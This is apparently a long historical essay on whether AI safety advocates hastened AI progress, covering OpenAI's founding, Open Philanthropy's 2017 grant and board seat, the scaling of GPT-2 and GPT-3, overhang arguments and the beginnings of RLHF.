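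The evidence supports a smaller claim than Yudkowsky's. OpenAI's founders set up a direct race between two groups that both took extinction seriously, years before anyone else was likely to. This could have trashed humanity's chances only if the earlier goodwill would otherwise have survived a decade of rising profits inside Google, and the promises Hassabis extracted when he sold DeepMind did not survive that decade.

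Yudkowsky blamed the founders for what they did with the warnings, not the warnings themselves. In the same interview he gave himself and MIRI some credit for the world not walking into the danger completely blind. He thought Musk had chosen openness because friends had called him a Luddite for worrying about AI. That is a guess, and Sutskever's email suggests a more practical motive, that openness helped with hiring.

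### Better them than Google?

The best defence of OpenAI starts from the premise in Altman's first email that AGI is coming whatever anyone does. If so, careful people who refuse to build it do not prevent it, but leave it to people who are less careful on average. A leader who has heard the warnings may hire people to work on safety, listen when they report a danger, and stop where another leader would see no reason to. Even a small difference of this kind could matter more than everything the lab does to speed up AGI.

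In 2015 the alternatives did look poor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. By his account, Google's co-founder was relaxed about human extinction. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company had the other big laboratory, dismissed Musk's fears in 2016 as "hysterical". OpenAI wrote the goal of benefiting all humanity into its articles of incorporation and employed Paul Christiano and other safety researchers for years.

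The community member who thought Yudkowsky "completely wrong" about his own influence made this argument but granted that having OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead was not ideal. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argues that OpenAI also helped by releasing useful but visibly fallible products, which gave the public something concrete to debate, and that it had behaved much as its announcements said it would.

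The weakness of the defence is that the founders of DeepMind, the front runner in 2015, had heard the warnings before Altman or Musk did anything about AI. OpenAI gave a fairly careful lab a rival rather than taking the lead from a careless one.

A defender can answer that DeepMind belonged to Google and that Hassabis might not have the last word, a worry that later events bear out. The dispute is then whether a second lab would be any harder to corrupt than the first, and the founders' own record is discouraging. Less than two years after the launch, Musk was demanding initial control of a planned for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure under discussion gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", which they had founded OpenAI to prevent.

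The defence also assumes that nobody could have stopped AI, or slowed it much. Altman asserted this in one line, and Musk doesn't seem to have challenged it. After the emails came out, one reader in the community drew the opposite lesson, that people should accept that AI will come but not hasten it themselves. The reader thought the founders had rejected this rule as too simple and had made things much worse by trying to join the race and steer it. A person can follow the rule without predicting anything, but it doesn't help someone who is convinced that the current leader's work will end in disaster.

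### Do warnings recruit builders?

In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, passed on the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up progress. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, but he said he had not seen the movement grapple with the idea much.

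A warning that AI could end the world also implies that AI could be the most powerful technology in history, and that whoever builds it first may determine the future. Musk and Altman also believed that nobody could stop AI's development and that the people in the lead could not be trusted, which made it easy to conclude that they should build it themselves. They gave less weight to the part of the warning about control. As Alexander pointed out within a week of OpenAI's announcement, it matters much less who owns a superintelligence if nobody knows how to make it do what its owner wants.

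The listener's character matters as well. Another reader of the emails suspected that the particular story about Page didn't matter, because Musk would have found some fault with any competitor. This reader thought that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it much better than anyone else. That would explain why they showed so little interest in joining somebody else's project to improve it. Hearing that AI is dangerous can convince such people that it is the most important thing to work on.

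Most of those who read *Superintelligence* or went to Puerto Rico did not start an AI company, but a warning can lead to a new lab even if very few people respond that way. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a warning reaches 30 people rich or well connected enough to found a lab, and that each has a 3 per cent chance of doing so in response. The chance that none of them does is 0.97³⁰, or about 0.4, so the chance of at least one new lab is about 60 per cent. The people giving the warning could be right about how nearly every listener would respond and still end up with a new competitor in the race.

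We cannot tell from one case what the real percentage is, or whether Musk and Altman would have built a lab anyway once DeepMind became famous. It is a little clearer whether the people who gave the warnings should have seen it coming. Yudkowsky went to the conference hoping for the opposite. Alexander wrote in 2015 that there had always been "a lurking fear that this would happen", and that he had hoped everyone was smart enough to cooperate. So at least some people in the community had considered the danger and trusted their listeners to behave better.

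In 2023 Yudkowsky told the hosts of a podcast that their interview with him would probably do more harm than good, because some listeners would decide that they had a brilliant idea about AI.

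## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the AI safety community's largest funder, announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was already more than a year old, and since the community could not undo its founding, Open Philanthropy decided to work with the lab.

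### What Open Philanthropy wanted

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant on its website, after OpenAI's staff had reviewed the text. The money was for "general support", so OpenAI could spend it as it liked, and most of the lab's work at the time was advancing the state of the art. But Open Philanthropy cared more about access to OpenAI than about what the money would buy, and wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, and to press for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems.

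Open Philanthropy expected a handful of companies to shape how advanced AI turned out. It looked for ones that employed top researchers, did leading work and were openly trying to build "transformative AI" (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did). OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on the risks. It also thought an ally inside could help safety researchers there do good work and make safety research more respectable elsewhere.

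OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger deal. So it could apparently have funded safety research alone, but it chose to support the whole lab to get a say in running it.

Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant do not mention the risk that the money would bring dangerous AI closer. The staff may have discussed this privately, since it wrote that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". It knew the case against OpenAI. It listed Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* among its sources, and said it had disagreed with the lab's original emphasis on distributing AI widely. By 2017 it believed that OpenAI had changed its position, and it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". That addressed the concern about openness but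 not the one about racing, since a lab can race just as hard while keeping its work secret.

The two organisations also had close social ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. It also said that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, without saying which ones. OpenAI was a leading lab in 2017, so an unbiased adviser could have picked it too. The ties matter more to a more subjective judgement on the same page, that OpenAI's leaders seemed "highly value-aligned with us", because Karnofsky's housemates knew those leaders well but also worked for them.

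### How much of OpenAI's money it was

OpenAI had launched with pledges of $1 billion, and $30 million is 3 per cent of that. But most of the pledged money never arrived. By 2019 the lab had raised only about $130 million in donations. If that total includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy's share was

30 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.23,

or nearly a quarter, not far behind the $38 million or more that Musk gave. Microsoft then invested $1 billion in 2019, so if the grant mattered to OpenAI's finances, it did so mainly in the first two or three years.

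The sum was also very large by the standards of AI safety. Seven months later, the same funder gave Yudkowsky's institute one eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

### Ben Hoffman's objections

Ben Hoffman, a blogger in the community who had once shared a house with Christiano, attacked OpenAI and the grant in two posts that spring. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he considered the consequences both if OpenAI and DeepMind were on a path to superintelligence and if they were not.

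If they were, a second strong lab was dangerous. DeepMind had been comfortably ahead and could stop to check its work. With a competitor close behind, each lab might skip safety steps for fear of finishing second. Hoffman also repeated Alexander's objection to openness. If they were not, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was a distraction. It would attract money and recruits who wanted to make AI safe, and would take up a good part of Karnofsky's time, while organisations working on the long-term problem lacked resources.

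Hoffman wrote that he had discussed this with many people who worried about AI. They often tried to make the best possible case for OpenAI, but he had not found anyone willing to say that they themselves thought OpenAI as conceived was a good idea. He admired Christiano and thought many of the lab's employees were sincere, but he couldn't see why safety research and a push for more powerful AI belonged in the same organisation.

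Hoffman seems to have misjudged the odds, since the kind of research both labs were doing led to today's most capable systems. But his argument also covered this more alarming case.

The replies were mixed. One reader doubted that removing OpenAI would help, because the American and Chinese governments were more likely to race. Another answered that a race with fewer contenders is easier to settle. A third expected OpenAI to improve the culture of AI research enough to outweigh any harm from faster progress. A fourth thought that Gym and Universe, two software tools OpenAI had released publicly, had probably made the world slightly worse by speeding up progress. But this reader also wondered whether more people like Christiano, working inside OpenAI, could gain enough influence to matter, which was much the same bet Open Philanthropy was making.

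Some people had called the board seat a bargain at 3 per cent of OpenAI's funds. Hoffman's other post, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), argued that the low figure should worry them. If the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public endorsement of it as a safety project.

A blogger who writes as Aceso Under Glass, and who disclosed a friendship with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed an endorsement. The blogger argued that OpenAI had famous founders and was hiring everyone it wanted, and suggested that it might have valued Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman replied that his concern was people who would become interested in AI safety a year later. They would find OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, hear no complaint from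 the other organisations it funded, and conclude that everybody agreed.

Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's $1 billion was only a pledge, so $30 million might be a large part of the money it had. This was a good guess, and it undermines the 3 per cent figure. Hoffman answered that this would be no better, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially scaling up an organisation that increased the danger.

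But a funder can strengthen a lab a little and still do good, if the director it places on the board changes enough of what the lab does. So whether the grant was worth making depends on how much Karnofsky was able to change at OpenAI.

### What the grant-makers have said since

Karnofsky defended the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, released in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad if all else is equal. But he did not accept that OpenAI was "a negative force". It had set some important precedents, and he thought it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called the grant "a completely different thing" from OpenAI's overall record, because it had bought a part in the lab's early decisions. He counted it among Open Philanthropy's better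 grants. (The published transcript has a stray "don't" in that sentence, but its ending, "not one of the worse ones", makes his meaning clear.)

Karnofsky probably recorded the interview before November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency company collapsed, because he spoke of the billionaire as a continuing donor. The interview would therefore predate ChatGPT, and it certainly predates the board's attempt to remove Altman. The podcaster Robert Wiblin has since interviewed Karnofsky at Anthropic. Karnofsky works there now, so he has evidently not given up on working inside labs.

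Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funded the grant, answered questions about it on the Effective Altruism Forum. He put the probability that OpenAI would not have got started without it at "effectively 0%". He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have set up its for-profit company and looked for investors before 2019. The original donors might also have given more. He recalled Altman's attitude as being that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join in, but "no worries if not". He hoped that its involvement had slowed things down.

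One questioner agreed that some people wrongly believe the grant created OpenAI, but said that critics often mean something else: without it the lab would have had less money, or would have had to accept worse terms from somebody else. Another compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a result impressive enough to bring in very large investors. With $100 million, the chance of at least one such result is

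1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

With $130 million, the probability of success is about 0.73, so the extra $30 million adds ten percentage points. If the lab already has $970 million, the same $30 million adds almost nothing, because success is nearly certain either way. The model is crude, but it shows why the difference between money pledged and money received matters so much.

Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had seen it repeatedly raise money on a good story and modest progress. He also noted that OpenAI could in theory have called on its original donors for up to $1 billion. They gave far less, which weakens this part of his argument. His experience at Vicarious is more persuasive, because Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, when it had no major product. If he is right that other money was available, the grant sped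 OpenAI up by months at most.

Open Philanthropy's staff have said less. A forum member remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, saying that the grant had led to good changes and had not been a bad decision in retrospect, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing the changes. This account is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it. Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant informally every year and more deeply after three years, asking among other things whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. When someone later asked whether Karnofsky had published any update on the results, the answer was "Not to my knowledge".

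Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy's staff do not appear to have publicly called the grant a mistake. In 2024, *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* criticised the grant on the basis of Open Philanthropy's own published reasons for it. One reader complained that bystanders could not tell from the post what the grant had been for.

### Why so few people objected

Hoffman had predicted that newcomers would mistake silence for agreement, and for the next five years there was little public discussion of OpenAI's effect on the danger from AI. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo lists only four examples from before ChatGPT: Alexander's essay and posts by Hoffman, Adam Shimi and Jacob Hilton.

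Shimi, an alignment researcher, asked on LessWrong in August 2020 whether OpenAI was increasing existential risks from AI (human extinction or something comparably bad). OpenAI had just released GPT-3, then its largest language model, and friends had been asking him about it. The only earlier discussion he had found was three years old.

Much of the conversation that followed was about his wording. After one reader objected, Shimi changed the question to ask whether OpenAI's work would *unintentionally* increase the risks, to avoid accusing anyone of bad motives. Another reader protested that some people really are evil, and that asking such questions is how people find out.

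One respondent said that OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible and was probably shortening timelines, but praised its caution in releasing models and its cap on investors' profits. A former MIRI employee gave two reasons why the subject was hard to discuss in public. Anyone could name three OpenAI researchers who made the world safer, but naming three who made it more dangerous would be very awkward, and the people who knew most about the lab were also closest to it. The same person recommended that people who took safety seriously consider working there.

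When Ngo reread Shimi's post in 2026, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, which on LessWrong counts as several ordinary downvotes. He thinks he did it because he "was scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI", and he is horrified at how sycophantic he was. The site's record confirms the vote, but he is reconstructing his motive years later. If he voted when the post was new, he was trying to protect OpenAI's goodwill before he joined the company in 2021. The post still ended up with a respectable score, but Ngo was probably not the only reader with that fear.

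Hilton worked at OpenAI when he published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in 2022. He disclosed that Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, and he did not present it as a full evaluation of the company's strategy. He rejected the beliefs that OpenAI was purely for-profit, that it did no work on aligning much stronger systems, and that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He also denied that its leaders dismissed existential risk or were unaware of the dangers of a race, though people can understand those dangers and still take part in a race. A critic thought that, whatever Hilton intended, the post made OpenAI look safer than it was.

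OpenAI also discouraged criticism more directly, through non-disparagement agreements. A commenter on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* found these troubling because it was hard to tell what signers thought from their silence. In 2024 OpenAI said it would remove the clauses from its standard departure paperwork. The same commenter saw the grant as an attempt at capture in the other direction, with Open Philanthropy using money and a board seat to try to gain influence over OpenAI, and considered this a fairly good plan.

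The plan's drawback was that Open Philanthropy had to stay on good terms with OpenAI to have this kind of influence. One forum critic called the plan the "have a good person standing nearby" theory and thought the community could have lobbied for regulation against OpenAI instead. The critic believed Open Philanthropy's cooperation with the lab did a lot to keep people from considering that. Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky that founding OpenAI had been a terrible idea was still unsure about the grant. This person argued that the harm to cooperation was already done by 2017, and that opposing OpenAI could have slowed AI only a little.

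### What the seat could do

Karnofsky had one vote among several on OpenAI's non-profit board, which had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive and, from 2019, also controlled the for-profit company that OpenAI created to attract investors. Moskovitz said that he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what one director changed on any board.

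While Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI employed well-known alignment researchers and capped its investors' profits, as a safety-minded director might have wanted. It also took $1 billion from Microsoft and trained GPT-3. Christiano and Amodei already worked there in 2017 and could press for safety without Karnofsky, so the hiring and the profit cap are weak evidence that his board seat made any difference.

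Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because of a conflict of interest: Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic that year. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but Open Philanthropy's published terms gave it no right to choose his successor. The grant therefore led to her later vote only if that guess is right.

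On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner voted for the dismissal, and Ilya Sutskever was reportedly a driving force (Nolan, 2025). The next day a member of the effective altruist community wrote that buying the seat still looked like a good bet, but worried that Altman and Greg Brockman would start a less careful lab, or return to OpenAI and remove the safety-minded directors.

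They returned within five days, and Toner left the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to quit, and many of them owned a stake in the for-profit company that Altman had built. They had also demanded an explanation, which the directors never properly gave. A commenter on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* considered this failure to explain the board's clearest error, since it could have stated its likely reasons, but did not think effective altruism was obviously to blame.

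Another member of the community still thinks $30 million was a reasonable price for a seat at what became the leading AGI company, and that the real mistake was not fighting harder to keep it. Perhaps Toner and her allies could have held on if they had explained themselves. But Open Philanthropy had bought a vote on who ran OpenAI, and by 2023 staff and investors could overturn that vote by threatening to leave with Altman. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, told Fortune that nearly half of the employees who once worked on long-term risks had left.

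## GPT-3: safety researchers who made language models larger

While Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board and pressed for more work on safety, some of the lab's safety researchers were making its language models much larger. Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team, co-led the work on GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). These programs learn to predict the next word of a text and are the direct ancestors of ChatGPT. In the earlier cases, members of the community had introduced, alarmed or funded the people who advanced capabilities, but here they advanced capabilities themselves.

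### From GPT-1 to 10,000 chips

GPT-1 (2018) was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and hardly anyone noticed it. According to Richard Ngo in *What just happened?*, Amodei wrote a long document around the same time arguing for the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, but never released it. Compute is computing power, and the hypothesis was roughly that general ability would come from applying fairly simple learning methods on a huge scale, without any new insight into intelligence.

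Amodei later told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI believed this more strongly than almost anyone else there. They also believed that scale alone would not give a model good values, so alignment would need separate work. Someone who holds both beliefs will expect powerful AI to arrive fairly soon and to be dangerous.

Radford and Amodei worked together on GPT-2. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how Radford collected more text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models. They stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. GPT-2 could do some basic summarising and question answering, although they had trained it only to predict words.

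GPT-2 also helped to pay for its successor. By Hao's account, Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. He wasn't excited by a program that played video games or a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. He wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April 2019 OpenAI's researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft's $1 billion investment therefore seems to have depended partly on language models, though Dustin Moskovitz may be right that OpenAI could have found money elsewhere.

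Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful available for training language models. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single model. At the time a few dozen chips counted as large-scale, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten a luxury. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some wanted to grow the models more gradually, which they considered more scientific and predictable.

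Hao reports that Amodei was adamant. He also had allies with their own motives: Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. They might well have built a large model without Amodei, though perhaps not such a large one so soon.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. Amodei told a16z, a venture capital firm, that he was really surprised it could write simple Python programs, because the conventional wisdom was that such models couldn't reason at all. He concluded that OpenAI could keep scaling them up and that they would become very good at reasoning.

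### The scaling laws paper

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist and close friend of Amodei's, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with Amodei, Sam McCandlish and other colleagues. They found that a language model improves smoothly and predictably as its parameters, training data or training compute increase.

They measured a model's error by its "loss", which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. As long as data and compute are plentiful, the loss is proportional to

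N^(−0.076),

where N is the number of parameters. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 multiplies N by 117, and 117^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70, so the formula predicts a loss about 30 per cent lower.

The formula held over an enormous range of sizes, so a lab could train a few small, cheap models, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a model a thousand times more expensive before paying for it. This made the formula useful, even though the improvement may seem small for a model 117 times larger. The lab could not predict which abilities, such as writing Python, would come with the lower loss, and no one had a full theoretical explanation for the formula. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the expectation that scaling will continue to work.

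The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that the scaling laws made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and that nobody would have been willing to do so otherwise. This is slightly overstated, since Microsoft agreed to invest before the scaling laws paper came out. But Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

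In a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the researcher Chris Olah explained that the safety team did this work because they thought forecasting AI trends was important if people were to take them, and safety, seriously. Amodei agreed. Unfortunately, a good forecast of how to improve language models also helps people improve them.

Ngo cited the paper as proof that Amodei would not hold back even research that directly sped up AI. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had kept it unpublished for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei being the senior author, and retracted the claim. The report of Amodei's opposition is second-hand, but there is also no good evidence that he pushed for publication.

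### The reasons they gave

Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that all seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic cared a lot about AI safety and preferred to work on it through experiments. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano and others used human feedback to train simple agents on toy tasks, such as doing backflips in a simulation. They wanted to try the method on language, but GPT-1 was too weak to make much use of it.

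In 2019 Amodei told Hao that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In the founders' conversation he called this "the whole reason" for scaling the models up. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, told Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine* that he and his colleagues had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

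The 2019 interview is the best of this evidence, because Amodei gave it before GPT-3 existed and before he had a rival company to defend. But "the whole reason" is an exaggeration, since he had at least one other reason. According to Hao, he recognised that larger models could worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about when it announced GPT-2. He therefore argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible without releasing the result immediately, because a careful lab with a long lead could use the time to make its model safe. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

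This plan could work only if OpenAI waited, but in June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 to outside developers. Amodei had not intended this and apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Hao writes that Altman had already decided how to deploy GPT-3 while letting the dissenters believe they still had a say. Amodei had greatly influenced the model's size but had very little influence over what the company did with it. He and his allies left within months.

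OpenAI's safety researchers were less united on scaling than outsiders have supposed. Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured the aggressive scaling of GPT-2, and that it became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support the scaling.

Irving took the case for scaling to DeepMind, which he joined in October 2019. Demis Hassabis thought language had limited value without experience of the physical world. Irving circulated a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", which argued that people have that experience and have already put what they know into words. He also knew, but couldn't openly say, that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. Mallaby credits Irving's arrival with tipping DeepMind in favour of scaling. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large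 language model.

Irving later left to join the British government's AI institute. Explaining the move, he wrote that safety work inside labs also speeds up AI. He still thought the arguments for doing that work were correct in many cases, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He has come closer to regret than Amodei has, though he does not call his work a mistake.

### The overhang argument

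Christiano has said that another "fairly common argument and motivation" in OpenAI's early days concerned *overhang*, or unused potential. If nobody builds large models while computers keep improving, a company that finally builds one can make it much larger very suddenly. Building large models early uses up that potential. Dangerous AI then comes sooner, but progress just before it is slower, so people have longer to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

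An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose a model trained with 1,000 units of compute is good enough to reveal the main safety problems and frighten governments, and a model trained with 8,000 units could take over the world. The largest training run anyone can afford is 1,000 units at the start of Year 1 and doubles every year.

If the labs always train the largest model they can, they reach 1,000 units at the start of Year 1 and 8,000 at the start of Year 4. That gives people three years to learn from alarming but manageable models. Now suppose everyone holds back until the start of Year 5, when they can afford 16,000 units. A company then discovers that scale works and goes from 1,000 units to 8,000 in six months. Dangerous AI arrives a year and a half later than in the first case, but people have had only six months to prepare with realistic models instead of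 three years.

Christiano thinks in hindsight that this effect was real. He guesses that it outweighed all the good the safety community's extra direct work would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. On this view, time is worth much more shortly before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers can experiment on similar systems and politicians are paying attention.

One objection is that it is hard to use up an overhang without making AI more capable. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a better answer by having the model write out its reasoning first. For a few years, only a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew the technique. Once it became public, labs began training models to do it, and capabilities improved significantly. The essay concludes that the delay had slowed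 progress drastically. But a commenter on Ngo's post, who had pressed the research group EleutherAI not to publicise the technique, is no longer sure that this made any difference.

Another difficulty is that the supply of chips responds to demand. Suppose that impressive early models persuade investors to pay for more chip factories, so that the largest affordable run triples every year instead of doubling. Getting from 1,000 units to 8,000 then takes

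ln 8 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.9 years

rather than three. The early start still gives more time than the sudden one, but over a year of the benefit has gone. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

Altman's conduct further hurt the argument's reputation. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, remembers him arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the compute overhang. Ngo took this seriously until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the overhang.

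### Ngo's objection and the replies

Ngo's main complaint in *What just happened?* is that safety researchers used the argument to justify speeding up whichever input to AI progress they wanted, such as algorithms, investment or public awareness, by assuming that something else would limit progress later. Between them they defended speeding up nearly every input, including visas for AI researchers and, in Ngo's conversations, a large European AI project. Their assumptions could each be correct in isolation but not all at once. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the supposed limit is always whatever no safety researcher has decided to work on yet.

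The supply of chips was the most plausible limit left, and a feedback loop in software would make that limit much weaker. AI systems that do AI research could discover algorithms that get more out of existing chips, and the improved systems could then discover better algorithms. In the example, suppose that a model trained on 2,000 units at the start of Year 2 takes three months to find methods that make every chip four times as productive. The labs would then have the equivalent of 8,000 units without buying more chips. The three years of preparation would shrink to 15 months, and dangerous AI would arrive about three years earlier than if everyone had waited.

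Ngo doesn't expect such a loop, but he points out that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously. He thinks they can't consistently do so while defending their earlier efforts to reduce the overhang.

Commenters on his post defended the argument. One replied that a software loop would also run more slowly with fewer chips, so starting it early still helps. The same commenter said the argument had always been for slower progress at each level of capability, not for a later arrival, and that slower progress is compatible with reaching every level sooner. Another thought that a race would have drawn money into chips whenever it began, and that spending would have risen more steeply if it had started later.

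These are good answers to the claim that the argument is incoherent, but they are less persuasive as a defence of the timing. One critic replied that the software loop now looks likely to begin before the labs have used up the overhang, and while hardware investment is growing fastest. If so, starting early added years when models were too weak to teach researchers much, and little of the promised slowness will come at the end. The commenter who had defended the argument against the software objection also granted that impressive models can undermine the argument by attracting money for chips.

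Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how people can supervise very capable AI, agreed with Ngo that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". But he still thinks language models are safer than the kinds of AI that might have come instead, partly because they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. This defence of the move to language models doesn't depend on the overhang arguments.

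### "Moderate accelerationists"

In a 2025 essay, Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run the training programme AI Safety Camp, accused Amodei and his circle of having acted from the start as "moderate accelerationists". Ellen was describing their conduct and accepted that they had real worries about safety. A reader complained that the label didn't make clear whether it meant motives or results. Ellen also cautioned that the essay was not a balanced analysis and that others, including Sutskever and Radford, had contributed to the work.

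In the essay's most telling point, Ellen asked why, if OpenAI's safety researchers wanted a long lead over careless competitors, they published papers showing those competitors what to do. The GPT-3 paper reported that making a model larger greatly improved its performance on many tasks. She also thought the researchers' reputation had confused the community. Everyone would have called it reckless if people at Meta with no interest in safety had made language models a thousand times larger in about three years, but because trusted friends did it, people could not decide whether to object.

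Ellen rejects the defence that somebody else would soon have done the same, relying largely on Hao's reporting. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean urged Google's researchers to pool their computers and train one giant model, but Google's leaders did not act on the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining what it would be useful for. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

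Hao goes further and concludes that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo thinks she underrates how quickly computing gets cheaper, which would eventually have let many others run the same experiment. Another commenter on his post, who is much more sympathetic to the safety community, estimates that it accelerated progress by two to four years at most. A harsh critic and a defender therefore give similar estimates, though both are guessing.

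The reporting about Google also suggests that GPT-3 alone did not set off the race among the technology giants. Google was the company best placed to copy GPT-3, but its leaders reportedly saw the results and did little for two years. GPT-3 had a quicker effect on researchers and at DeepMind, which put more resources into language models because of it.

One of Ellen's readers conceded that releasing GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines with no direct safety benefit", but still thought that the sooner GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, the better. Without OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, this reader argued, companies that didn't care about the danger would have built large language models later, on better chips, and everything would then have happened faster. When Ellen asked about the extra chips the race had led to, the reader accepted that there were more of them but maintained that an early start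 still made the final stage slower.

Their underlying disagreement was about how anyone might solve alignment. The reader expected solutions to come from working with actual models, and so wanted those models early and a long final stage. A slower final stage does little to make up for the years lost before it if alignment needs decades of theory first, or if, as Ellen thinks, nobody can control such systems at all.

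## Human feedback training and ChatGPT

GPT-3 could write about almost anything, but users struggled to get it to write what they wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers at OpenAI had been developing since 2017, solved much of this problem by training models to produce answers that human raters prefer. The researchers meant it as a first step towards controlling powerful AI, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led much of the work, has defended it in public and has argued with Oliver Habryka of LessWrong about how much sooner AGI will arrive because of it.

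### Compare, score, optimise

GPT-3 learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story-writing exercises. InstructGPT, the version the researchers had trained with human feedback, began to tell the story.

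OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step is ordinary supervised learning, and much of the later argument about ChatGPT concerns how far a company could have got with it alone.

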